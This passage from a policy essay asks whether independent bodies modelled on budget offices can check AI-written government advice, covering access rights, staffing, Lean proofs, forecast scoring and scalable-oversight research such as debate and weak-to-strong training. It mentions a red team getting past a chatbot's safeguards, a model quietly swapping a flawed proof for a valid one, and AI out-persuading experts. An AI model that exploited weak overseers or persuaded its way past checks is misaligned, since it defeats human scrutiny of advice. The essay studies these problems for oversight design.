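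A checker's freedom to publish does not override a contract. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. If an AI developer's terms contained a similar clause, a checker might need the company's consent to publish her results, even if no minister could block them.

A ban on instructions covers the least, because the developer can influence the checker by shaping the model she uses. If a company trains its model to be polite about government policy, for good commercial reasons, a checker who uses it to draft her criticisms may get milder drafts, and an update could make them milder still. The research on correlated errors suggests that if the same model also wrote the ministry's advice, it may repeat the mistakes she is looking for. She might not notice either effect.

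A checker can use AI tools for routine jobs such as searching documents, much as auditors have used commercial software for decades without losing their independence. The comparison fails when the checker relies on a model's judgment about work that the model's maker sold to the ministry. Unlike such a model, a spreadsheet does the same sum the same way for everyone, and its maker has no stake in whether a pension forecast is right.

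Governments could close most of these gaps by contract if they acted before buying. A ministry could refuse to use any system for policy advice unless the developer agreed to keep the relevant version available, give the checker access within days and let her publish what she finds. The checker could pay for that access herself and use another company's model for her own analysis. She could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so its developer couldn't change or withdraw her copy. That model might be less capable than the ministry's, which would be a serious drawback for some tasks.

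Running her own copy would also make her responsible for its security, which can fail, as the OBR's experience with its website shows. Haskel said that using the most advanced AI tools requires equally advanced cyber-security, and he was less sure that the OBR had reached that level. A checker who held a ministry's confidential data and unpublished advice would be an attractive target for attackers. Moving her work to the ministry's secure servers would make her more dependent on the ministry, though less dependent on the developer.

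The ministry would also normally negotiate the contract with the developer, and it has little reason to use its bargaining power to get terms that make its own advice easier to criticise. Parliament should therefore write the checker's access into law, as it did with the OBR's right to government information. A large country could probably insist on this, but a developer might refuse to sell to a small one on those terms.

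## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

A legal right to test a ministry's AI system is of little use to a body with nobody who can run the tests. Copying the scoring bodies will therefore work only if the bodies that check AI advice can recruit and keep competent staff. A few large budget offices have done this, but most budget offices are very small.

### Six and a half people

The median independent fiscal institution in the EU has 6.5 staff, and the median number of economists and lawyers is four, according to the European Commission. The middle half of institutions have between 4 and 20 staff. Spain's has 67 and Germany's has about one, although a separate forecasting group does part of the German work.

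Their size limits what they can check. About half of these institutions endorse or assess the government's budget forecast before parliament votes, but most have no full forecast of their own to compare it with. Only a few base their assessments on their own costings of policies, while the rest can review a ministry's work but can't score it.

Some independent scoring bodies can't fill the posts they have money for. They must follow civil service pay scales, which makes it hard to attract and keep suitable people, and slow hiring puts off other candidates. These bodies mostly need economists, who are cheaper and easier to find than people who understand how AI systems work internally.

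Austria's central bank employs the six staff of the country's fiscal council on the bank's pay scale instead of the civil service scale, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In return, one of the bank's directors must approve each candidate the council chooses. The council considers its funding comfortable. A body that checked AI advice could make a similar arrangement with a central bank or a university, provided the host had no stake in the advice.

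CBO has about 270 people, while the OBR makes up for its small team by drawing on other departments' staff. GAO's science and technology team is the nearest thing to a technical adviser for a legislature. Washington Monthly put it at 150 full-time employees in 2023, including nuclear physicists and computer scientists. Transformer put it at more than 100 in 2026, so either the team has shrunk or the two publications counted differently.

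Congress has had mixed results from this team. The team compiled more than 70 policy options for Congress as it wrote the 2022 law to subsidise computer chip factories. But the work came late, mostly summarised ideas from elsewhere, and included little about how to turn them into law. The team's director thought its influence was probably limited.

The team had more effect on a Homeland Security project that would have used machine learning to detect biological attacks. In 2021 it warned that limits in the underlying technology could lead to more false alarms. The department agreed and withdrew the project, at least temporarily. GAO's scientists could use their own knowledge to test a claim about sensors, but they could not use physics to work out how much Congress should spend on chip factories.

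### What the British institute can do

Britain has shown most clearly that a government can hire AI specialists. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is part of the science department, so it is less independent of ministers than the OBR. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counts roughly 100 employees. The institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the newspaper's figure is probably low.

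The institute did some impressive work in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. The institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

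In September, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, according to a government spokesperson in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Companies still decide what access the institute gets. The Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

These tests had a result that everyone could recognise. A model either completes all 32 steps of an attack or stops at one of them, and a chatbot either gives the recipe for a weapon or refuses. A recommendation to raise the pension age has no such result, and the people checking it would need to know about pensions as well as AI.

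A body that checked AI policy advice would therefore need people from two very different job markets. Most of its staff could be economists and policy analysts of the kind CBO already employs, but it would also need a few engineers to rerun the ministry's model, vary its instructions and read its logs. Ten engineers would add less than 4 percent to CBO's headcount. But two engineers on the top salary advertised by the British institute would cost more than a third of the median EU fiscal institution's budget, which is about €900,000.

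### The pay gap

The British institute can pay this much because the government exempted it from the usual civil service limits. According to *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advertisement copied on ResumeGeni, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the base salary. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base salary, excluding the allowance.

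Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Such packages may cover several years, but even $2 million spread over four years would be $500,000 a year, about two and a half times the top of the institute's pay range (roughly $195,000).

The gap in the US is similar or larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that AI companies frequently pay new PhD graduates twice the pay cap for almost all federal employees. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

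Some specialists accept the lower pay because they care about the work. Staff at the British institute call it a "tour of duty", and the Federation points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite the pay, for more freedom in their research. A government can offer some of that freedom, including the chance to publish, but it loses one of its few advantages as an employer when it keeps the results secret. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, often for good security reasons. A body checking pension advice would have far fewer such reasons.

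Staff on a tour of duty also leave when it ends, and their replacements have to learn the job. If that takes a new analyst six months, the office spends a tenth of its staff time on learning when people stay for five years, a quarter when they stay for two, and half when they come on one-year secondments.

The AI Security Institute has already had several changes of leadership. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances, and the Cabinet Office announced that she would stay on as vice-chair (*Dr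 Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director.

The institute kept testing new models throughout, and none of this shows that it is in trouble. But the government has kept giving it more work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits the institute to publishing details of new international standards and offers its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. The government is at least paying for some of this with an extra £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced in October.

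### Three bosses in four months

The US equivalent was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would pay the salaries of about 50 people at the top of the British range, leaving nothing for computing power, pensions or offices.

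Its leadership has been less stable than Britain's. Collin Burns lost the director's job within a week of starting in April 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* recounts reports suggesting that the administration forced him out because he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees the centre, then took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

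Other staff have left too. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its safety evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials will soften the centre's findings to suit the AI industry.

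More money would help, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. But a higher salary wouldn't have saved Burns's job, and the administration hasn't explained why Fall left. A good engineer with several job offers will probably hesitate to join an office that may get another director, or another boss in the White House, before she finishes her first project.

### Ways to find the staff

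Exempting a checker from civil service pay limits is the simplest remedy, and the British institute shows that it can work even when pay stays below private salaries. It will cause some resentment, because a young engineer may earn more than the economist who leads the review. It also gives ministers a new way to pressure a checker, since they can withdraw the exemption. The law that creates the body should therefore include the exemption.

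Fellowships and secondments are a quicker way to bring in technical staff. In the US, TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Britain's science department runs year-long secondments from industry. Transformer reports that critics say such fellowships too often have links to technology companies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks they do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

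Short-term appointments suit a member of Congress who needs someone to tell her what to ask at a hearing, but they are a poor way to staff a checking body, where people have to follow a ministry's forecasts for years and remember what went wrong last time.

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federally funded research centre. The government pays for such a centre and sets its goals, but an outside organisation runs it and can set pay without following civil service rules. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The Federation suggests starting with a few dozen people and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares a full-sized version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

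That comes to roughly $186,000 a person, including equipment and overheads. A body exempt from civil service pay rules evidently still can't pay AI-industry salaries unless someone provides the money. New centres have also taken about 18 months to set up, by which time a ministry may be using a different model. Existing centres have had problems with micromanagement and gradually expanding missions.

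The proposal has a more basic problem as a model for checking policy advice, although the Federation didn't design it for that. The laboratory would support the administration's AI agenda, including the promotion of American AI exports, so a legislator would have reason to doubt its report on an American company's system. A centre that worked for Congress, as CBO does, would avoid that conflict.

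Contracting out is faster still. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of how much risk AI models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the US centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Contracting out makes sense for a specialised test that a small office couldn't write, but the office still needs someone who can judge whether the test is any good. A checker that bought in all its expertise could end up in the same position as the Dutch identity office with its passport software.

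AI tools could take over some junior staff work, such as tracing sources or comparing two versions of a costing, but a checking body would still need people who notice when the tools are wrong. It would also need to consider who supplies the tools. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may suit a lab that studies diseases but not a body that has to judge those companies' models.

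A small permanent team with a pay exemption is probably the best of these options, with secondments and contractors for particular jobs. Small countries could share a team, since thirty institutions with four analysts each can't all hire a good AI engineer. More than half of the EU's fiscal institutions already rely on other bodies for things like IT, premises or seconded staff. Countries that shared a team would have to agree on whose ministry it examined first, but that is much easier than finding a good engineer for each country.

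### When the staff have worked for the developer

The people best able to test an AI model have often worked for a company that makes one. Leung came from OpenAI, and the British institute's scientific leaders have between them run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A checker that excluded everyone with this background would lack much of the expertise it needs.

Shares are the easiest conflict to deal with. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the British institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. A $1,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth about $225,000 at that price, ignoring any dilution from new shares. Few people on a government salary would give that up lightly, so a checker with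 a strict rule on shares will lose some good candidates.

Past employment is a harder conflict of interest to deal with than a financial stake, which can be sold. The usual answer is to keep former employees away from their old company's products. That works in an office with 100 technical staff, but in a team of two engineers it could remove half of the expertise whenever the ministry used a model from one engineer's former employer. A body with a small team should try to hire from different companies or from universities.

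The reported treatment of Burns went much further than this. If someone is disqualified from running the centre because she worked at a company the administration is fighting with, the rule protects the administration more than it protects the public. Other researchers in the industry will also conclude that a government job may depend on how well their former employer gets on with the president.

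A tester's future employer is a more worrying source of conflicts of interest than her previous one. A tester on a two-year tour of duty may expect to apply to the company whose model she is testing, and she could go easier on it without fully realizing it. Many public bodies make departing staff wait before they join a company they have dealt with. For a senior researcher who could earn five times the federal pay cap, a one-year wait could cost as much as five years' pay at the cap. The checker would have to compensate her for the wait or accept fewer applicants.

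A checker can also make a lenient test easier to spot by publishing its methods and naming who did the work. As Washington Monthly complained, GAO's report on the semiconductor shortage relied partly on outside experts but didn't name them, so readers couldn't tell whether an expert who wanted less regulation stood to gain financially from it. Where a test can be published safely, the checker could have a second person repeat part of it, preferably someone who has never worked for the developer and has no plans to.

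## Checking advice from a more capable system

A well-paid and independent team may still be less capable than the system it has to check. Its engineers could rerun the ministry's model, read all the logs, and still miss the mistake in a 400-page recommendation. This matters less for claims that are far easier to check than to produce.

### Why checking can be easier

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication, which even someone who could never have found the answer can do. Some policy problems work the same way. Suppose a ministry wants tax rates that raise £2 billion without costing any type of household more than £10 a week. An AI system might try millions of combinations to find them, but a checker can run its answer through a tax model once to see whether it meets both conditions.

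A recommendation usually presents its plan as the best one available. Running the plan once can't confirm this, since an untried plan may be better. A checker can refute the claim by finding one better plan, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. This is one reason contesting advice is easier for a weak checker than certifying it.

Even in mathematics, answers usually aren't easy to check. For *FrontierMath*'s collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI looked for ones where a computer could verify a proposed solution automatically, and found most of them in two fields, combinatorics and number theory. Mathematicians usually present their research in papers, which Epoch AI considers laborious and error-prone for people to evaluate. It also doesn't trust AI systems to evaluate advanced material accurately.

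### Five parts of one recommendation

Suppose an AI system advises a government to replace a tax break for childcare with free nursery places. The claims in its report would need very different checks.

| Part of the advice | Example | How to check it | What the checker takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Under the new formula, no parent loses money by earning more | Software tests every step | That the formal statement matches the actual rule |
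| Calculation | The plan costs £900 million a year | Rerun it, then change the assumptions | The data, and whatever the model leaves out |
| Factual claim with a source | A similar scheme abroad raised mothers' employment | Read the source | That the system didn't omit studies with other results |
| Forecast that resolves | 70 percent of eligible families will join within a year | Wait and score it | That a good record carries over to other questions |
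| Judgement that never resolves | Children will earn more as adults than under any other plan | Examine the reasons and compare rival estimates | Most of the conclusion |

The government would mainly want to know about the last row, which is the hardest to check. Formal proofs are rare in policy analysis, although tax and benefit formulas are precise enough to allow some.

A source can also be real and still give a false impression. In 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the work told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. To catch this, a checker has to know the literature, because looking up the listed citations won't reveal missing ones.

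### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A weak checker does best when the work it checks is a formal proof. OpenAI provided a large test of this on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed complete solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The checking software is far less capable than the model that wrote the proofs, but it only has to apply fixed rules of logic.

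Readers of the other results have to rely on experts. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain problems (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised 14 others, whose faults ranged from citations to the proofs themselves (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). The three withdrawals are weak evidence of the overall error rate, since nobody could have read more than a fraction of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or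 fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs without Lean verification (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public, about the company's latest results. She writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". She doesn't name the result, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol found a real mistake or couldn't follow the argument. A ministry that asked an older model to judge a newer one would often face the same uncertainty.

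Lean checks establish that a proof supports its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. *Paper2Lean* (2026) used AI agents to translate 20 research papers into Lean. Four experts then compared 494 formal statements with the originals and judged 473 of them (95.7 percent) faithful, but the other 21 had also passed Lean. The same problem occurs in OpenAI's collection, where the formal version of one manuscript omits a condition that the written version requires. Both *LeanReviewBench* (2026) and OpenAI's own documentation describe the omission.

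A written argument can also be wrong when the formal proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a short example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

which is true, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the wrong factors give −1 where the correct value is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

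Bastounis and his co-authors found larger mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five, which gives a weaker result. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A ministry could easily have a similar problem if its spreadsheet was correct but the memo the minister read gave the wrong reasons for the result.

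OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, shows how much people can check without following a proof. Five outside physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code stated the intended problem, although they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI's press release claimed too much. The official description of the prize problem accepts the weak kind of existence result that OpenAI proved only if the solver also proves further properties. This objection doesn't dispute the Lean check, but concerns the significance of the result, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

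A proof can even be correct but useless as an explanation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released around 17 million lines of Lean code that he believed proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked the code and expressed confidence in it, but nobody had published a readable explanation. Mathematicians can use a theorem before they understand it, but a minister who closes a tax break has to give a reason to the people who lose money.

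### What a random sample can miss

A checker can't read every claim in a long report, so she might take a random sample. If 2 percent of the claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.98^150). Sampling therefore detects careless work with little effort, and she needs roughly the same sample for a report of 3,000 claims as for one of 30,000.

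The 95 percent chance holds only if she recognises every mistake she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 78 percent. If she recognises one in ten, it falls to 26 percent. Her chances will probably be worse with a more capable system, since it is likely to have removed the obvious mistakes.

Random sampling will probably miss a single wrong assumption, even one that decides the result. Suppose the nursery plan costs £900 million a year, and the government recovers £12,000 in taxes and lower benefit payments for each parent who takes a job because of it. The AI system forecasts that 90,000 parents will do so, which would bring in £1.08 billion, £180 million more than the plan costs. If only 60,000 do, the government recovers £720 million and the plan loses £180 million. If that forecast is the only error among the report's 3,000 claims, a random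 sample of 150 has a 5 percent chance of including it.

She would do better to look for the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion. Dividing £900 million by £12,000 shows that the plan breaks even if 75,000 parents take jobs. She can then spend most of her time on the evidence for how many will. It would also help to check which claims depend on others, since OpenAI's sign error invalidated two further papers.

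This method only works for assumptions that the model contains. If nurseries can't hire enough staff and the model doesn't include staffing, the checker can change every number in the model and never discover the problem. To find it, she would need to know something about nurseries or ask someone who runs one.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are easier to check because nobody needs to understand how the forecaster reached them. The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, scores probability forecasts against what happened:

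score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The rule rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

Suppose a ministry's AI system and an economist both make four forecasts about the first year of the nursery plan.

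| Question | Outcome | AI system | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will 200,000 families apply by June? | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Will average nursery fees fall? | Yes | 80% | 60% |
| Will the scheme exceed its budget? | No | 20% | 40% |
| Will 1,000 new nurseries open? | No | 70% | 60% |

The AI system's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.49, for a score of about 0.15. The economist scores about 0.19, so the AI system did better despite its miss on the last question. But four questions are far too few to show reliably which forecaster is better. If the system had said 95 percent on the last one, its score would have been about 0.25 and the economist would have done better.

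Even a good record on several hundred questions might not justify trusting the system about effects 20 years away. A forecaster can do well on next year's figures by assuming they will resemble this year's, without understanding what the policy does. Small errors also grow over time. If a forecast of wage growth is too high by 0.3 percentage points a year, the error after one year is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but after 20 years the predicted wage is about 6 percent too high.

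The long-run questions may also be unanswerable because, as with a budget score, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) makes the same point about AI simulations of how people will respond to a policy. Researchers can sometimes get round this when a government introduces a policy in some areas before others, so a checker could reasonably ask for a staged start. A staged start would help measure early effects, such as those on parents' employment, but would help much less with effects on the children decades later.

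### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. Most of these methods use AI to make the judge's work easier.

In AI-assisted critique, a model looks for flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. The method works because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Someone who would never have noticed a missing condition can often confirm that it is missing once the model points it out.

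*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) tested AI critique on much harder material. People had translated 50 of the journal's theorems into Lean and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes over several rounds. The models found errors in 11 translations and, in 7 other cases, an assumption missing from the original paper. The researchers checked the findings before correcting anything, and nobody has found another mistranslation since they published the dataset. A scrutiny body could copy this arrangement fairly directly, although a disputed assumption about parents' behaviour would often be harder to settle than a missing condition in a theorem.

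In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. When the debaters disagree about a long argument, one picks the step it disputes and the other has to break that step into smaller ones. They continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. In a simple experiment, a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

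Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in natural language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

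In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text. The results were mixed when the judge had all the information but was less capable. A scrutiny body with good access rights would be closer to the second case, because it could read the whole report and might still fail to follow it. This weakens the case for relying on debate to check policy advice.

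*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on a subject closer to politics. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers who disagreed or a single adviser. Debate improved their accuracy by 10 percent overall. It helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics, so the people who most need to change their minds may benefit least. The tests of correlated errors suggest that debaters can also share a mistaken belief, in which case neither has a reason to challenge it.

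In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the approach at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using the weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. They measured success as:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

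If the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the strong student trained on its labels scores 70, and the same strong model trained on correct answers scores 80, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels, so it outperformed its supervisor. Results were much worse on chess puzzles, where the student recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, and stronger students recovered a smaller share with any given supervisor. Calculating the share also requires correct answers, which a checker won't have for the nursery plan's long-run effects.

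*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT, measured how the success of oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They gave models Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 of every 11 points. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 percent in three other games. The rates fell further as the gap widened. In these artificial contests the stronger system worked against its overseer, which a ministry's model may not do. Still, a body that succeeds about half the time cannot credibly certify anything, though it might raise some useful objections.

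### When the advice is convincing

It looks very unwise for a checker to judge an argument they can't follow by how convincing it sounds, though they may be tempted to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) supports this with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people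 who started out opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

Suppose that half of all AI recommendations are right. If a plainly written report convinces a reader 80 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, a convinced reader has an 80 percent chance of being right. Suppose instead that a more persuasive system convinces her 95 percent of the time when it is right and 75 percent when it is wrong. Once convinced, she has only a 56 percent chance of being right (0.95 / 1.70), though she feels just as sure.

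Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A scrutiny body could therefore limit the length of an AI-written summary and check the calculations before reading the prose. That seems sensible, but Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with members of the public, not officials reading reports. The AI systems' lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so expertise offers some protection.

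In Khan's debate experiment, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which seems to conflict with Hackenburg's results. The results probably differ because each of Khan's debaters had an opponent to expose its weak points, while the people in Hackenburg's conversations heard only one side. A legislator who reads a single polished report also gets only one side.

### How researchers test automated policy analysis

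Researchers who test AI on policy analysis also have to decide who judges the answers. Le and colleagues describe a review of 35 studies that used AI to simulate groups of people. Fifteen of those studies checked their results only for plausibility. A persuasive model could do well on such a test without predicting anything correctly.

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system's predictions with public records. Given a proposed law or regulation on AI, the system has to predict whether it will pass, which of 34 types of organisation or group it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. The benchmark uses policies from before 2024 for training and later ones for testing, although a model's original training data may already include the outcomes.

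The main tests use 679 cases that people annotated from cited evidence. A separate AI model labelled another 4,235 records and had to quote the passage that supports each label. Researchers can train systems on these records, but the headline results exclude them. The AI labels outnumber the human cases by about six to one, so a system trained on them may learn the labelling model's mistakes, though the main tests don't score it on agreement with an AI judge.

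A high score would still be limited evidence that the system gives good advice. The benchmark scores the system on whether a policy helped or harmed a group, but not on how much or why. It also can't test whether another policy would have worked better.

### What a weaker checker can report

A checker can judge each part of a recommendation separately and give verdicts other than approval or rejection. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that uses AI agents and Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, does this for each numbered result. It can mark a result as fully verified, or as verified on condition that certain listed assumptions hold. It can also record a problem after independent confirmation, or leave the check unfinished and explain where it stopped.

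A report on the nursery plan could use the same categories. The checker could verify the cost of £900 million using the ministry's data, and verify the saving on condition that at least 75,000 parents take jobs. She could record a problem if a cited study found no effect on employment. She would probably have to leave the claim about children's adult earnings unfinished. Whether the plan is fair to parents who stay at home isn't a question of accuracy.

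She could use AI tools for much of this work if she kept them away from anything ordinary software can settle. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a system that works this way. A language model judges whether a formal statement matches the one in a paper, and a fixed program separately checks whether anyone has proved it. The model may mislabel a statement by mistake, but it can't turn an unproved result into a proved one. Similarly, a scrutiny body could use AI to search the evidence on parents' employment and conventional software to rerun the budget.

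A weaker body can therefore check some parts of a more capable system's recommendation, but it is doubtful whether it can check the parts that often matter most. The checker would still have to trust that the data are accurate, that the model leaves out nothing important, and that the system didn't overlook a much better plan. The more capable the ministry's system is, the harder the last two are to judge. If the recommendation depends on a long-run claim that the checker can't verify, she should say so on the first page of her report.

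## Recommendations that rest on values

Two people can agree on all the facts and still want different things, so a checker who could follow every step of an AI system's reasoning might still be unable to say whether its recommendation was right. The case for copying scoring bodies depends on the checker being able to assess a recommendation separately from the values it rests on. Budget offices come close to this, but they work under unusually helpful conditions.

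### What makes a proposal scorable

CBO can score a bill because Congress has settled on one main quantity, the effect on the deficit, and usually on how to measure it. When senators disagreed about the baseline in 2025, CBO produced two scores with opposite signs.

How England should reform social care is a much more open question. Social care means help with everyday tasks, such as washing and dressing, for older and disabled people. A commission led by Baroness Casey will report to the prime minister on reform by summer 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent Commission on Adult Social Care* (2025). An AI system could produce its own plan in minutes, but a scoring body would struggle to check it.

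| What scoring needs | A US budget score | A plan for social care |
|---|---|---|
| One main quantity | Dollars added to the deficit | Cost, quality of care, relatives' time and fairness, with no agreed way to add them up |
| An agreed baseline | Usually current law | People disagree about what is wrong now |
| A fixed window | Ten years | Several decades, with no natural end |
| Data that later arrive | Annual tax receipts and spending | Patchy records from thousands of employers |
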